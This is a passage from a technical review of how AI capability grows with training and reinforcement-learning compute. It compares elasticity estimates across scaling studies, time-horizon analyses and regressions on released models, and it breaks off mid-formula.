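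The slow start comes partly from the formula. Khatri and colleagues left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, when the pass rate rose quickly and almost in a straight line. A straight-line rise means an elasticity of the gain of about one, whereas the formula would give about two. Their data support the bend towards a ceiling much better than the slow start.

Near the ceiling, the remaining shortfall A − R shrinks as a power law in compute with exponent B. Doubling reinforcement learning compute cuts this shortfall by about 75 percent, while doubling pretraining compute cuts reducible loss by only about 12 percent under the Chinchilla refit. Reinforcement learning on a fixed model and set of problems therefore reaches most of its possible gains quickly. To keep improving, a developer has to raise the ceiling with a larger model, longer answers or a better recipe.

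### What the 2026 studies add

Research from 2026 has made the ceiling look less certain. Several groups fit the score as a straight line against the logarithm of compute, rather than as an S-curve or a power law. This formula has no ceiling, but the elasticity still falls as the score rises, as on any logarithmic curve.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two forms by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some coding problems. They fitted a straight line and an S-curve to each run, and the fits were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then extended training to 350 steps, which took the total compute to almost twice the amount used for fitting. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. In the mixed run, the average score levelled off as the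 S-curve predicted, and the straight line overpredicted it by a growing amount.

Twofold is a short distance for such a test. In the invented run above, the pass rates at half, one and two times the midpoint are 33, 45 and 57 percent, which lie exactly on a straight line against log compute. The runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) were also too short to pin down a ceiling, so the paper fits a straight line to the part of the curve that was observed and presents it as a local approximation to the S-curve. Cheng and colleagues also cite Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, in which training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

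*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports power laws for how the best model size, batch size and learning rate change with compute. A developer can use them to choose these settings for a given amount of compute, but not to predict how much capability that compute will produce.

The elasticity also depends on the tasks tested. Cheng and colleagues' fitted curves predicted mathematics scores reliably but were more erratic for coding and planning. Training on mathematics raised scores on some unrelated tests and lowered them on others, and the same training data often moved the scores of a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions. Khatri and colleagues mostly measured progress on problems drawn from the training collection, where a smooth curve is most likely.

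### Reinforcement learning compared with longer reasoning

A developer can also use more compute at inference, by letting the model reason for longer as it answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord compared the two approaches using OpenAI's published benchmark results. He estimated that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute, so each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raises the score half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute.

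Ord's essay *How well does RL scale* attributes most of the benefit of reinforcement learning to longer chains of thought that the model can use productively. Training also improves results at a fixed answer length, but Ord thinks the improvement is too small to drive progress. Developers could afford the large recent increases in reinforcement learning compute only because they started from a very low base. For R1-Zero, for instance, DeepSeek used 3.75 percent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Ord expects further gains to come mainly from longer reasoning, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

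Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, agrees that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference compute, adding more inference often seems cheaper than more training. But it points out that there is little data on reinforcement learning, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI trained o1 and o3. The price of reaching a given level of capability also falls quickly, so answers that are expensive now may not stay expensive. Reinforcement learning can also enable a model to solve tasks that it could not otherwise solve with any amount of inference compute.

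The controlled runs give mixed evidence on that last claim. Cheng and colleagues counted how often a model solved a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, which is another way to spend inference compute. On BoxNet, a task that the base model almost never solved, reinforcement learning raised success on a single attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and success within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent. Although both rates rose, the elasticity of success with respect to the number of attempts fell from 0.32 to 0.24. More often, especially in mathematics, training raised success on a single attempt but lowered success within 1,024 attempts, so the return to reinforcement learning on those tests was negative by the second measure.

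Ord's ratio is best read as a rough estimate that holds only locally. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues covers about a 67-fold range without the excluded opening, far short of 10,000-fold. On an S-curve with B near 2, a fixed model would make almost its entire gain well within a 10,000-fold range, and the ratio would change throughout. Their experiments do support Ord's view that long answers matter, since raising the permitted length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the ceiling.

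Even at Ord's rate, training can be cheaper than extra inference for a popular model. Suppose a reinforcement-learning run costs $1 million and each answer costs one cent. Training at 10,000 times that scale would cost $10 billion once, while using 100 times the inference would add 99 cents to every answer. Training becomes cheaper after about 10 billion answers.

### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's own models show what happens to an estimate that counts only pretraining. In November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's loss measurements as part of a proposal to use loss as a shared yardstick. Kaplan's response compared losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

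| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

These scores are close to those in Epoch AI's public index, which gives o1 142.7 and o3 147.1, but they do not come from it. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of longer reasoning, because o3 also reasons at length before answering.

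GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than one point of the 22-point difference in their scores.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is a measurement artefact, and notes that OpenAI had little held-out text to measure with. A change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may also distort the loss figures, but it came with GPT-4o, so it should affect comparisons with GPT-4 more than this one.

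Suppose a later model had ten times GPT-4o's pretraining compute, which added 10 points, and also received the training and reasoning time that separate o3 from GPT-4o, which added 22. A study that plotted scores against pretraining compute would attribute all 32 points to that compute. Under Epoch AI's rough rule of five points per doubling of the time horizon, the study would estimate the elasticity of the time horizon at 1.9 when the true value was 0.6, so the omission alone would make diminishing returns look like increasing returns.

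Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model loss, ECI scores rose over time 52 percent as fast as the frontier for open-weight reasoning models, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models.

Comparing o1 with o3 gives a crude direct estimate of the elasticity for reinforcement-learning compute. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased this compute more than tenfold between the two models. The score rose by 6.5 points on Anthropic's index and 4.4 points on Epoch AI's, which implies an elasticity of the time horizon of at most about 0.4 and 0.3, respectively. Both estimates are probably too high, because o3 likely benefited from other improvements as well.

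Combining pretraining and reinforcement learning into total training compute does not solve the problem. If a model starts with the same reinforcement-learning share as R1-Zero, 3.75 percent, and its pretraining is held fixed, multiplying its reinforcement-learning compute by ten raises total compute by a third. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 3.5, and the one after that by 8. If each step improved capability by the same factor, the elasticity with respect to reinforcement-learning compute would be constant, but the elasticity with respect to total compute would fall more than sevenfold from the first step to the third.

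## From fewer errors to longer tasks: why the two can show different returns

Loss is an average over single tokens, but a model usually needs many correct tokens in a row to complete a task. The same training runs can therefore produce tiny gains in accuracy per token and large gains in the length of the tasks a model can finish.

### From loss to accuracy

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, derive the link from loss to accuracy. Suppose an answer takes T tokens and all of them have to be right. If the reducible loss per token is L, the model produces each correct token with a probability of about e^(−L). If the tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability e^(−LT). Reducible loss falls as a power of compute C, so

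accuracy = exp(−T × A × C^(−α))

where A is a constant and α is the compute exponent, written κ in the Chinchilla calculations above. For a 100-token answer, accuracy is 2 percent when L is 0.04. As L halves to 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.0025, accuracy climbs to 14, 37, 61 and 78 percent. The loss falls by the same proportion each time, while accuracy follows an S-curve that rises fastest, per doubling of compute, at 37 percent.

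The elasticity of accuracy under this formula is α × (−ln accuracy), which shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100 percent. With the Chinchilla refit's exponent of 0.178, each extra unit of compute adds less accuracy than the last once accuracy passes about 0.1 percent. The S-curve has a steep middle only because compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

Once errors are rare, the error rate is roughly L × T, so halving it takes as much compute as halving the reducible loss. Under the refit, that is about 49 times the original amount.

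### Why benchmark scores were hard to predict

Real benchmarks did not follow such a simple curve at first. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the problem for multiple-choice tests, using five model families. They started with the log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer, then followed each step that turns it into a score. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the log-probability correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90 percent of questions. When they compared the correct answer's probability only with those of the other listed options, the share fell to 40 percent. Scoring answers as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

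A forecast of accuracy has to account for the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as to the right answer. A larger model might raise the probability of the right answer from 10 to 20 percent, which lowers its loss. If it also raises the probability of a wrong answer from 5 to 25 percent, its choice changes from right to wrong.

A year later, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by predicting accuracy directly from compute. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters, tested them on twelve benchmarks and fitted

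−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

with separate constants for each benchmark. This is the curve derived above, with the answer length absorbed into A. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. Fits to the smaller runs predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute to within about two percentage points on average. Predicting the loss first and then converting it into accuracy gave errors of more than four points, even though that method often fitted the smaller runs well.

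The two studies are compatible, since Schaeffer and colleagues looked at individual questions and Krajewski and colleagues at averages over whole benchmarks, where much of the noise cancels. The direct method works only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task, and it depends on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on general web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance, so the elasticity for those tasks was close to zero.

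### From step accuracy to task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply similar reasoning to tasks with many steps. Assume that each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what came before, and that any error ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ, and the length that a model completes half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

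The table gives this length for three levels of step accuracy. It also gives the compute each level needs, relative to the first, if the error rate per step falls as C^(−a).

| Step accuracy | Steps completed half the time | Compute, a = 0.178 | Compute, a = 1 | Compute, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 49 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 415,000 | 10 | 4.6 |

As a model's accuracy on each step rises, each further percentage point adds more to the length of task it can complete half the time. Between 99 and 99.5 percent accuracy, that length grows by 139 steps per percentage point, and between 99.5 and 99.9 percent by 1,386. Similarly, as the length doubles from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, the step accuracy needed rises from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92 and 96 percent, so the gains in accuracy shrink while length grows exponentially. Flat scores on short tests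 are therefore weak evidence that progress on long tasks is slowing.

Measuring length instead of accuracy does not by itself turn diminishing returns to compute into increasing ones. When errors are rare, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so if the error rate falls as C^(−a), length grows as C^a, with elasticity a. Each extra unit of compute then adds more steps than the last only if a is above one. With a at 0.178, the first improvement in the table adds 1.4 steps per extra unit of compute and the second adds about 0.001. With a at 1, both add 69. With a at 1.5, the first adds 118 and the second 182.

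An exponent of 0.178 means that ten times the compute multiplies task length by only 1.5. The worked example at the start, based on a round figure for released models, gave a factor of eight. Part of the difference could come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which released models also use. The exponent for loss may also be wrong for tasks that depend on a few difficult tokens.

Fogelson and colleagues, who include the original "Meek Models" authors, point out that the choice between error rate and task length also changes that paper's argument. Suppose a poor developer's model fails on 1 percent of steps and a rich developer's on 0.1 percent, and both then become ten times more reliable. The gap in error rate shrinks from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points, while the gap in task length grows from 624 steps to about 6,200. Fogelson and colleagues prove that if two developers' compute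 grows at different exponential rates, the gap between them always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit. On a measure without one, it closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, in well-behaved cases more slowly than log log C. A buyer who checks an AI system's code every few hours may soon find the cheaper model good enough, while one who wants it to work alone for as long as possible will keep noticing the difference.

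### Testing models on long, simple tasks

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so the failure rate reflects how reliably a model carries out a known procedure.

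Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when the best model, a Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, answered without writing out its reasoning, its chance of having made no errors fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per step, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size. However, each family had at most four sizes, and Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law.

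Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which the researchers attribute to the length of the text. This problem almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, and larger models were affected at least as much. Errors therefore made later errors more likely, which contradicts the assumption that steps are independent.

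The result changed when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was then about the same however many errors the history contained. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trained them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the history. Another is that the setup removed their earlier reasoning from the history, which made each turn more independent. Deleting the history also helped models without reasoning, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

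Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, completed more than 100. Among leading models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Under the constant-accuracy formula, those lengths imply about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet, a difference of only 0.04 percentage points in step accuracy. The conversion is rough because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one at a time.

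### Does the failure rate stay constant?

METR's time horizons allow a similar test on more realistic work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent's success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with the 50 percent time horizon as its half-life. Doubling a task's length would square the probability of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

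This model fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own S-curve, with one fewer constant. It also explains why horizons at different success rates double at nearly the same pace, since all are inversely proportional to the failure rate. But it predicts that the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, while Kwa and colleagues found a quarter to a sixth. The model fitted human performance even less well. People completed about half of tasks lasting 1.5 hours. At a constant failure rate, they would complete 0.4 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent. (Ord gives the predicted rate as 6.25 percent, which is the figure for 6 hours.)

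Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 after a new analysis fitted a more flexible curve,

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

where t is task length and λ sets the overall time scale. A k of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a lower k means that the rate falls as the task continues. The estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer time scales but much the same k. METR's S-curve fits slightly better than this one, and the two differ about 20-fold on the length of task that an agent can complete 99 percent of the time, so estimates for very reliable work are highly uncertain.

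Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of a test's tasks have a half-life of four hours and the other half 15 minutes. The average success rate is 45 percent on one-hour tasks and 36 percent on two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate would give 45 percent squared, or 20 percent, on the two-hour tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to decline, even though it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve of success against task length with either of the two shapes above is compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task.

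Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information, because they show how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Zhao estimated k within tasks from METR's repeated runs. The estimates pointed to a rising failure rate for all five frontier models in the older data and nine of ten in the newer data, and Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate. The evidence for a rising rate is fragile, because in the newer data it disappeared for all ten models when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on.

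It also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple calculations. A Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. These results correspond to average error rates of 0.6 and 1.4 percent per step. The drop was larger for gpt-oss-20b, which was tested on tasks of 48 and 96 steps. Most of the Qwen3 model's drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. So even when a model reasons, its accuracy per step can depend on the length of the whole task.

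This dispute affects the elasticity. Suppose the failure rate at every point in every task falls in proportion to C^(−a) as compute C grows. If the curve with exponent k describes each task, the time horizon grows as C^(a/k), so its elasticity is a/k. With a at 0.178, a k of 0.6 gives an elasticity of 0.30. If k only looks low because the test mixes tasks that each have a constant failure rate, the true k is 1 and the elasticity is 0.178. Zhao's median estimate for frontier models in the newer data, a k of about 1.9, gives 0.09. In all three cases, an elasticity near one would require errors to fall much faster than the loss curve implies.

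### Recovering from mistakes

The step formula also assumes that models never repair an error. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examines successful runs by AI agents on 36 tasks. The agent made an error, diagnosed it and fixed it in 39 to 44 percent of those runs, depending on how it had been trained.

If a model repairs a fixed share of its errors, it can complete longer tasks, but the elasticity stays the same. If that share grows with compute, task length can rise much faster than the error rate falls. Suppose the error rate halves from 1 to 0.5 percent while the share of errors repaired rises from 50 to 90 percent. The rate of unrepaired errors then falls tenfold, and the length of task the model completes half the time grows from 138 to 1,386 steps. If that took 49 times the compute, the elasticity would be 0.59, compared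 with 0.178 if the repaired share had stayed constant.

Kwa and colleagues found signs of such an improvement when they read failed runs. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from 2023, but only 2 of 32 by o1. The samples are small, and the tasks o1 failed were harder. The two models differ in training method as well as compute, so we can't tell from these counts how much of the improvement came from compute.

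## Comparing released models of different sizes

Developers rarely publish controlled experiments on their largest models, but they do release the models. Researchers can estimate each one's training compute and regress a capability score on the logarithm of compute. The slope is the number of points the score rises for each tenfold increase in compute. Training effort here means training compute, which is mainly pretraining compute for most of the models in these studies.

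Early comparisons used one benchmark at a time. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compared models on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and on MATH Level 5, which has hard competition problems. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations did little better than guessing. Above that, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5 it rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter.

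Slopes like these describe the steep middle of an S-curve, so they can't be extended far. At 12 points per tenfold increase, a model that starts at 50 percent would pass 100 percent on the fifth increase.

### The slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index

ECI has no such ceiling. Using Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues regress ECI on the logarithm of training compute and find that each tenfold increase in compute raises the index by about 15 points, the gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.

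Epoch AI takes the benchmark scores from its own test runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI score, and it also needs an estimate of its training compute to enter the regression. Epoch AI refits the index whenever new results arrive, so the scores of old models can shift slightly. It doesn't use compute to fit the index, so any relationship between ECI and compute comes from the data.

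Cunningham and colleagues present 6.5 as a rough figure. Ho and colleagues ran a similar regression on an earlier set of models and got a slope of 0.22 on their original scale for each 2.7-fold increase in compute (95 percent interval 0.19 to 0.24). That converts to about 12 ECI points per tenfold increase (95 percent interval 10 to 13), using the two models that anchor the index. The newer estimate of 15 falls outside this range, so the choice of models and the version of the index probably matter more than the interval suggests.

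The scores also contain error. For example, Epoch AI gives o1 a 90 percent interval of 140.9 to 143.7. The choice of benchmarks can affect the scores too. Ho and colleagues fitted their index separately to benchmarks that leading developers report and to benchmarks those developers don't report. Models scored about 0.12 units (roughly three ECI points) higher on the first set, although a difference that small could be chance.

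### Newer models have more compute and better methods

The most serious problem with comparing released models is that large models tend to be new, and new models benefit from better algorithms and data. Denain found that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperformed older ones trained with the same compute.

The size of the resulting bias follows from a short calculation. Suppose the score S depends on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency:

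S = b + k(log C + log A)

Suppose also that log A rises by δ for each unit of log C across the models in the sample. A regression of S on log C alone gives a slope of k(1 + δ) instead of k. If compute at the frontier grows 4.5-fold a year while efficiency triples, δ is log 3 / log 4.5, or 0.73. A regression limited to frontier models would therefore overstate the return to compute by 73 percent. Both δ and the bias are lower in a sample that includes small new models as well as large ones.

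One remedy is to compare models of different sizes that were trained with the same methods. Ho and colleagues did this for three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The slopes were 0.18 for the first generation, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Their average, 0.168, corresponds to about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. The slope across all models was about 30 percent higher, as expected if better methods inflate it. But the comparison covers only twelve models from one developer, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why the Llama 3.1 slope was so much lower.

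Another remedy is to keep all the models and add release date to the regression. Using this method, Ho and colleagues found that capability at fixed compute rose by 0.37 units a year, equivalent to a roughly 20-fold annual gain in compute efficiency. Those two figures imply a compute slope of about 0.12, or 7 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues place less weight on this estimate because compute and methods improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate by regression. Experiments that change the method while holding compute fixed can separate them more cleanly.

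The bias probably also differs by task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 5,000 existing evaluations of open-weight models and ran more than 2,000 new ones. They estimated the score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good later training, rather than the average score. They defined this attainable score as the 98th percentile among models whose base model used that much compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the attainable score was 56 percent on MMLU-Pro and 54 percent on MATH Level 5.

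Zhang and colleagues tested whether the attainable score changed over time by fitting the curve to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. If the curve had not changed, about 98 percent of the newer models should score at or below it. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the share was within two percentage points of that figure. On MATH Level 5, newer models beat the old curve more often than expected. The same pattern appeared when they tested models released up to March 2026. Better methods may therefore have added little to the apparent return to compute on tests that mostly require knowledge, but more on mathematics.

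### Time horizon against compute

A blog post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, combined METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates. Time horizon grew as compute to the power of 0.694, so ten times the compute was associated with tasks about five times as long. The fit was loose (R² = 0.73), and time horizon followed release date more closely than compute. For example, Qwen2 72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer time horizon. With only four GPT models, the exponent fell to 0.509, or tasks 3.2 times as long for ten times the compute. Those models come from different generations, so this estimate still includes the effect of better methods.

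Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, split the growth of the time horizon into a part due to compute and a part due to software. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, which gives

growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where ε is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to compute. If ε is known, the growth of the horizon and of compute can be measured, and algorithmic efficiency accounts for the rest.

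One study estimated the elasticity, ε, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share a training recipe. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. The estimated elasticity was 0.454, which implies that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, compute accounts for about 54 percent of the growth in time horizon and software for 46 percent. But the 95 percent interval for efficiency growth runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year, so compute's share could be roughly 30 to 70 percent.

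The table puts the estimates on a common scale. Where a study measured capability with an index, the last column uses Epoch AI's rough rule of five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon.

| Estimate | What it holds fixed | ECI points per tenfold compute | Elasticity of time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | nothing | 15 | 0.90 |
| Ho and colleagues, all models | nothing | 12 | 0.73 |
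| *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, all models | nothing | not measured | 0.69 |
| Ho and colleagues, Llama families | training recipe | 9 | 0.55 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | training recipe | not measured | 0.45 |
| Ho and colleagues, all models | release date | 7 | 0.41 |

The three estimates meant to hold methods fixed fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other three fall between 0.7 and 0.9. The studies share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. Still, every estimate is below one, which means each extra unit of compute yields less than the one before.

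Even the lower estimates are well above the 0.178 that follows from the Chinchilla refit if errors at each step fall in proportion to reducible loss. Longer reasoning can't explain this gap, because Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are not reasoning models. At an elasticity of 0.454, the 49- to 88-fold increase in compute that halves the reducible loss would lengthen the time horizon about six- to eightfold, whereas the simple step formula predicts a doubling. One possible explanation is that the errors that end a long task fall faster than the average error in predicting text. Inferring time horizons from benchmark scores may also exaggerate the differences between models.

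### Is the line straight?

If capability is measured as exp(ECI), a straight line on a plot of ECI against log compute means that the elasticity is constant and the superelasticity is zero. Cunningham and colleagues think the superelasticity is close to zero because the relationship has looked nearly straight over many orders of magnitude of compute. They call this a best guess, since nobody has estimated the superelasticity directly. Ho and colleagues also saw a roughly straight relationship, but their calculations assume a straight line, and they acknowledge that the true relationship might bend.

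A moderate bend in the trend would be hard to see. If the first tenfold increase in compute adds 15 ECI points and each later one adds 10% less than the one before, the score rises by 52 points after four steps instead of 60. The best straight line through the five scores is still within 1.4 points of each, about the margin of error on o1's score alone. A large sample averages out random errors of that size, but not the advantage that newer methods give the largest models. That advantage can make the trend look straight even if it would bend when every model used the same methods.

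Zhang and colleagues provide some support for the view that ECI rises in a straight line with log compute. If it does, each benchmark's score should follow an ordinary S-curve. Their S-curve predicted the next period's attainable scores as well as a more flexible curve whose steepness could change with compute. However, they also let the S-curve level off below 100 percent, which could absorb some of any bend in the relationship between ECI and log compute. Compute also improved the predictions only modestly, since ignoring it raised the average error by about a quarter.

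Other evidence points to falling returns. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They corrected each MMLU-Pro score for guessing, then converted it to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Under the S-curve that defines ECI, the log-odds of a benchmark score are linear in capability, so this is in effect the ECI regression with a single benchmark. Their regression also controls for release period and developer.

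Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 percent or from 80 to 90 percent. But when Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers at the median amount of compute, the same increase added 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half, a difference more than twice its standard error. The return to compute on the log-odds scale therefore appears to fall by more than half between smaller and larger models, although each half contains only 61 models.

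Whitfill and colleagues also found that the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. Within their two families, a single slope still explained 91 percent of the variation in log time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. One possible cause of the levelling off is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models reduced only the parameter penalty. Replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same predicted loss raised the share explained to 95 percent.

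Some curvature remained after that correction, so Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve in which the elasticity is βC^ρ. Their estimate of the exponent ρ, called the superelasticity, was negative, so the elasticity falls as C grows. This curve explained 97 percent of the variation, which is only a small improvement, but it changes forecasts substantially. In their model, a slowdown in OpenAI's compute growth delays a one-week time horizon by two years if the elasticity is constant and by seven years if it falls as fitted.

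Scores on human exams suggest steadier returns, though the evidence is thin. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model by a little over one standard deviation of human ability within a profession. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on several exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. On competitive programming and mathematics, o1 and o3 each improved on its predecessor by about the same amount. A straight line would predict equal gains from successive tenfold increases, but the compute figures are partly guesses and the essay calls its argument speculative. Effective compute also includes better methods, so this slope isn't comparable with those in the table.

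A proper test for a bend would need newer data. Cunningham and colleagues ask for capability and compute estimates that cover a wide range of effective compute and extend beyond 2024. Ideally, these would include several models of very different sizes from each recent training recipe, with reinforcement-learning compute counted separately. Otherwise, a line fitted to old and new models would mix two kinds of training. This matters because Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among other models.

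If the slope of 15 still held, the 12-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 would correspond to about six times the compute with methods unchanged. Checking this would require reliable compute figures for both models, but few exist for models released after 2024.

### Guessed compute and selective release

Many developers don't disclose how much compute they use, so researchers have to guess. Random errors in the guesses make the slope too shallow. If the true compute of the models in a sample has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the guesses are typically off by half an order of magnitude, the estimated slope is about 20 percent too low. Guesses that rely on a model's performance make the slope too steep, because an analyst who assumes that a strong model used a lot of compute builds the relationship between compute and performance into the data.

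Mertens and colleagues took parameter and data estimates for 16 closed models from a single website, LifeArchitect.AI. Leaving those models out did not change their broad conclusions, but the guesses matter a great deal for frontier models. They estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. At the fitted slope, that should have raised the log-odds by 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5. After allowing for progress in methods and differences between developers, GPT-4.5 fell 1.3 further below expectations than Llama 2 70B did. Diminishing returns or an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute could explain this shortfall. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much compute as estimated, and the slope stayed the same, compute would account for 2.1 of the rise and the shortfall would shrink to 0.5. Such errors could also explain part of the low slope among large models, since closed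 models with guessed compute tend to be large.

Developers also choose which models to release. A large model is expensive to run, so a company has little reason to release one that barely improves on its smaller models. If the disappointing large models stay private, the slope among released models is too steep. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes the slope too shallow, because the small model benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own total. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis, but developers often don't say which models they distilled. Adding the Qwen 2.5 family, which they had excluded for this reason, lowered their average slope only slightly, from 0.168 to 0.163.

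Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developer, adjusting for compute and release period. Those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. With differences that large, a company's choice of which models to release can considerably change the apparent return to compute.

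## Separating compute from better algorithms and better data

If some developers use compute dozens of times as efficiently as others, a forecaster needs to know how capability responds to better methods as well as to compute. Most forecasts assume that it responds in the same way. Let T be training compute and A algorithmic efficiency. If capability depends only on their product, effective compute, then

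capability = F(A × T)

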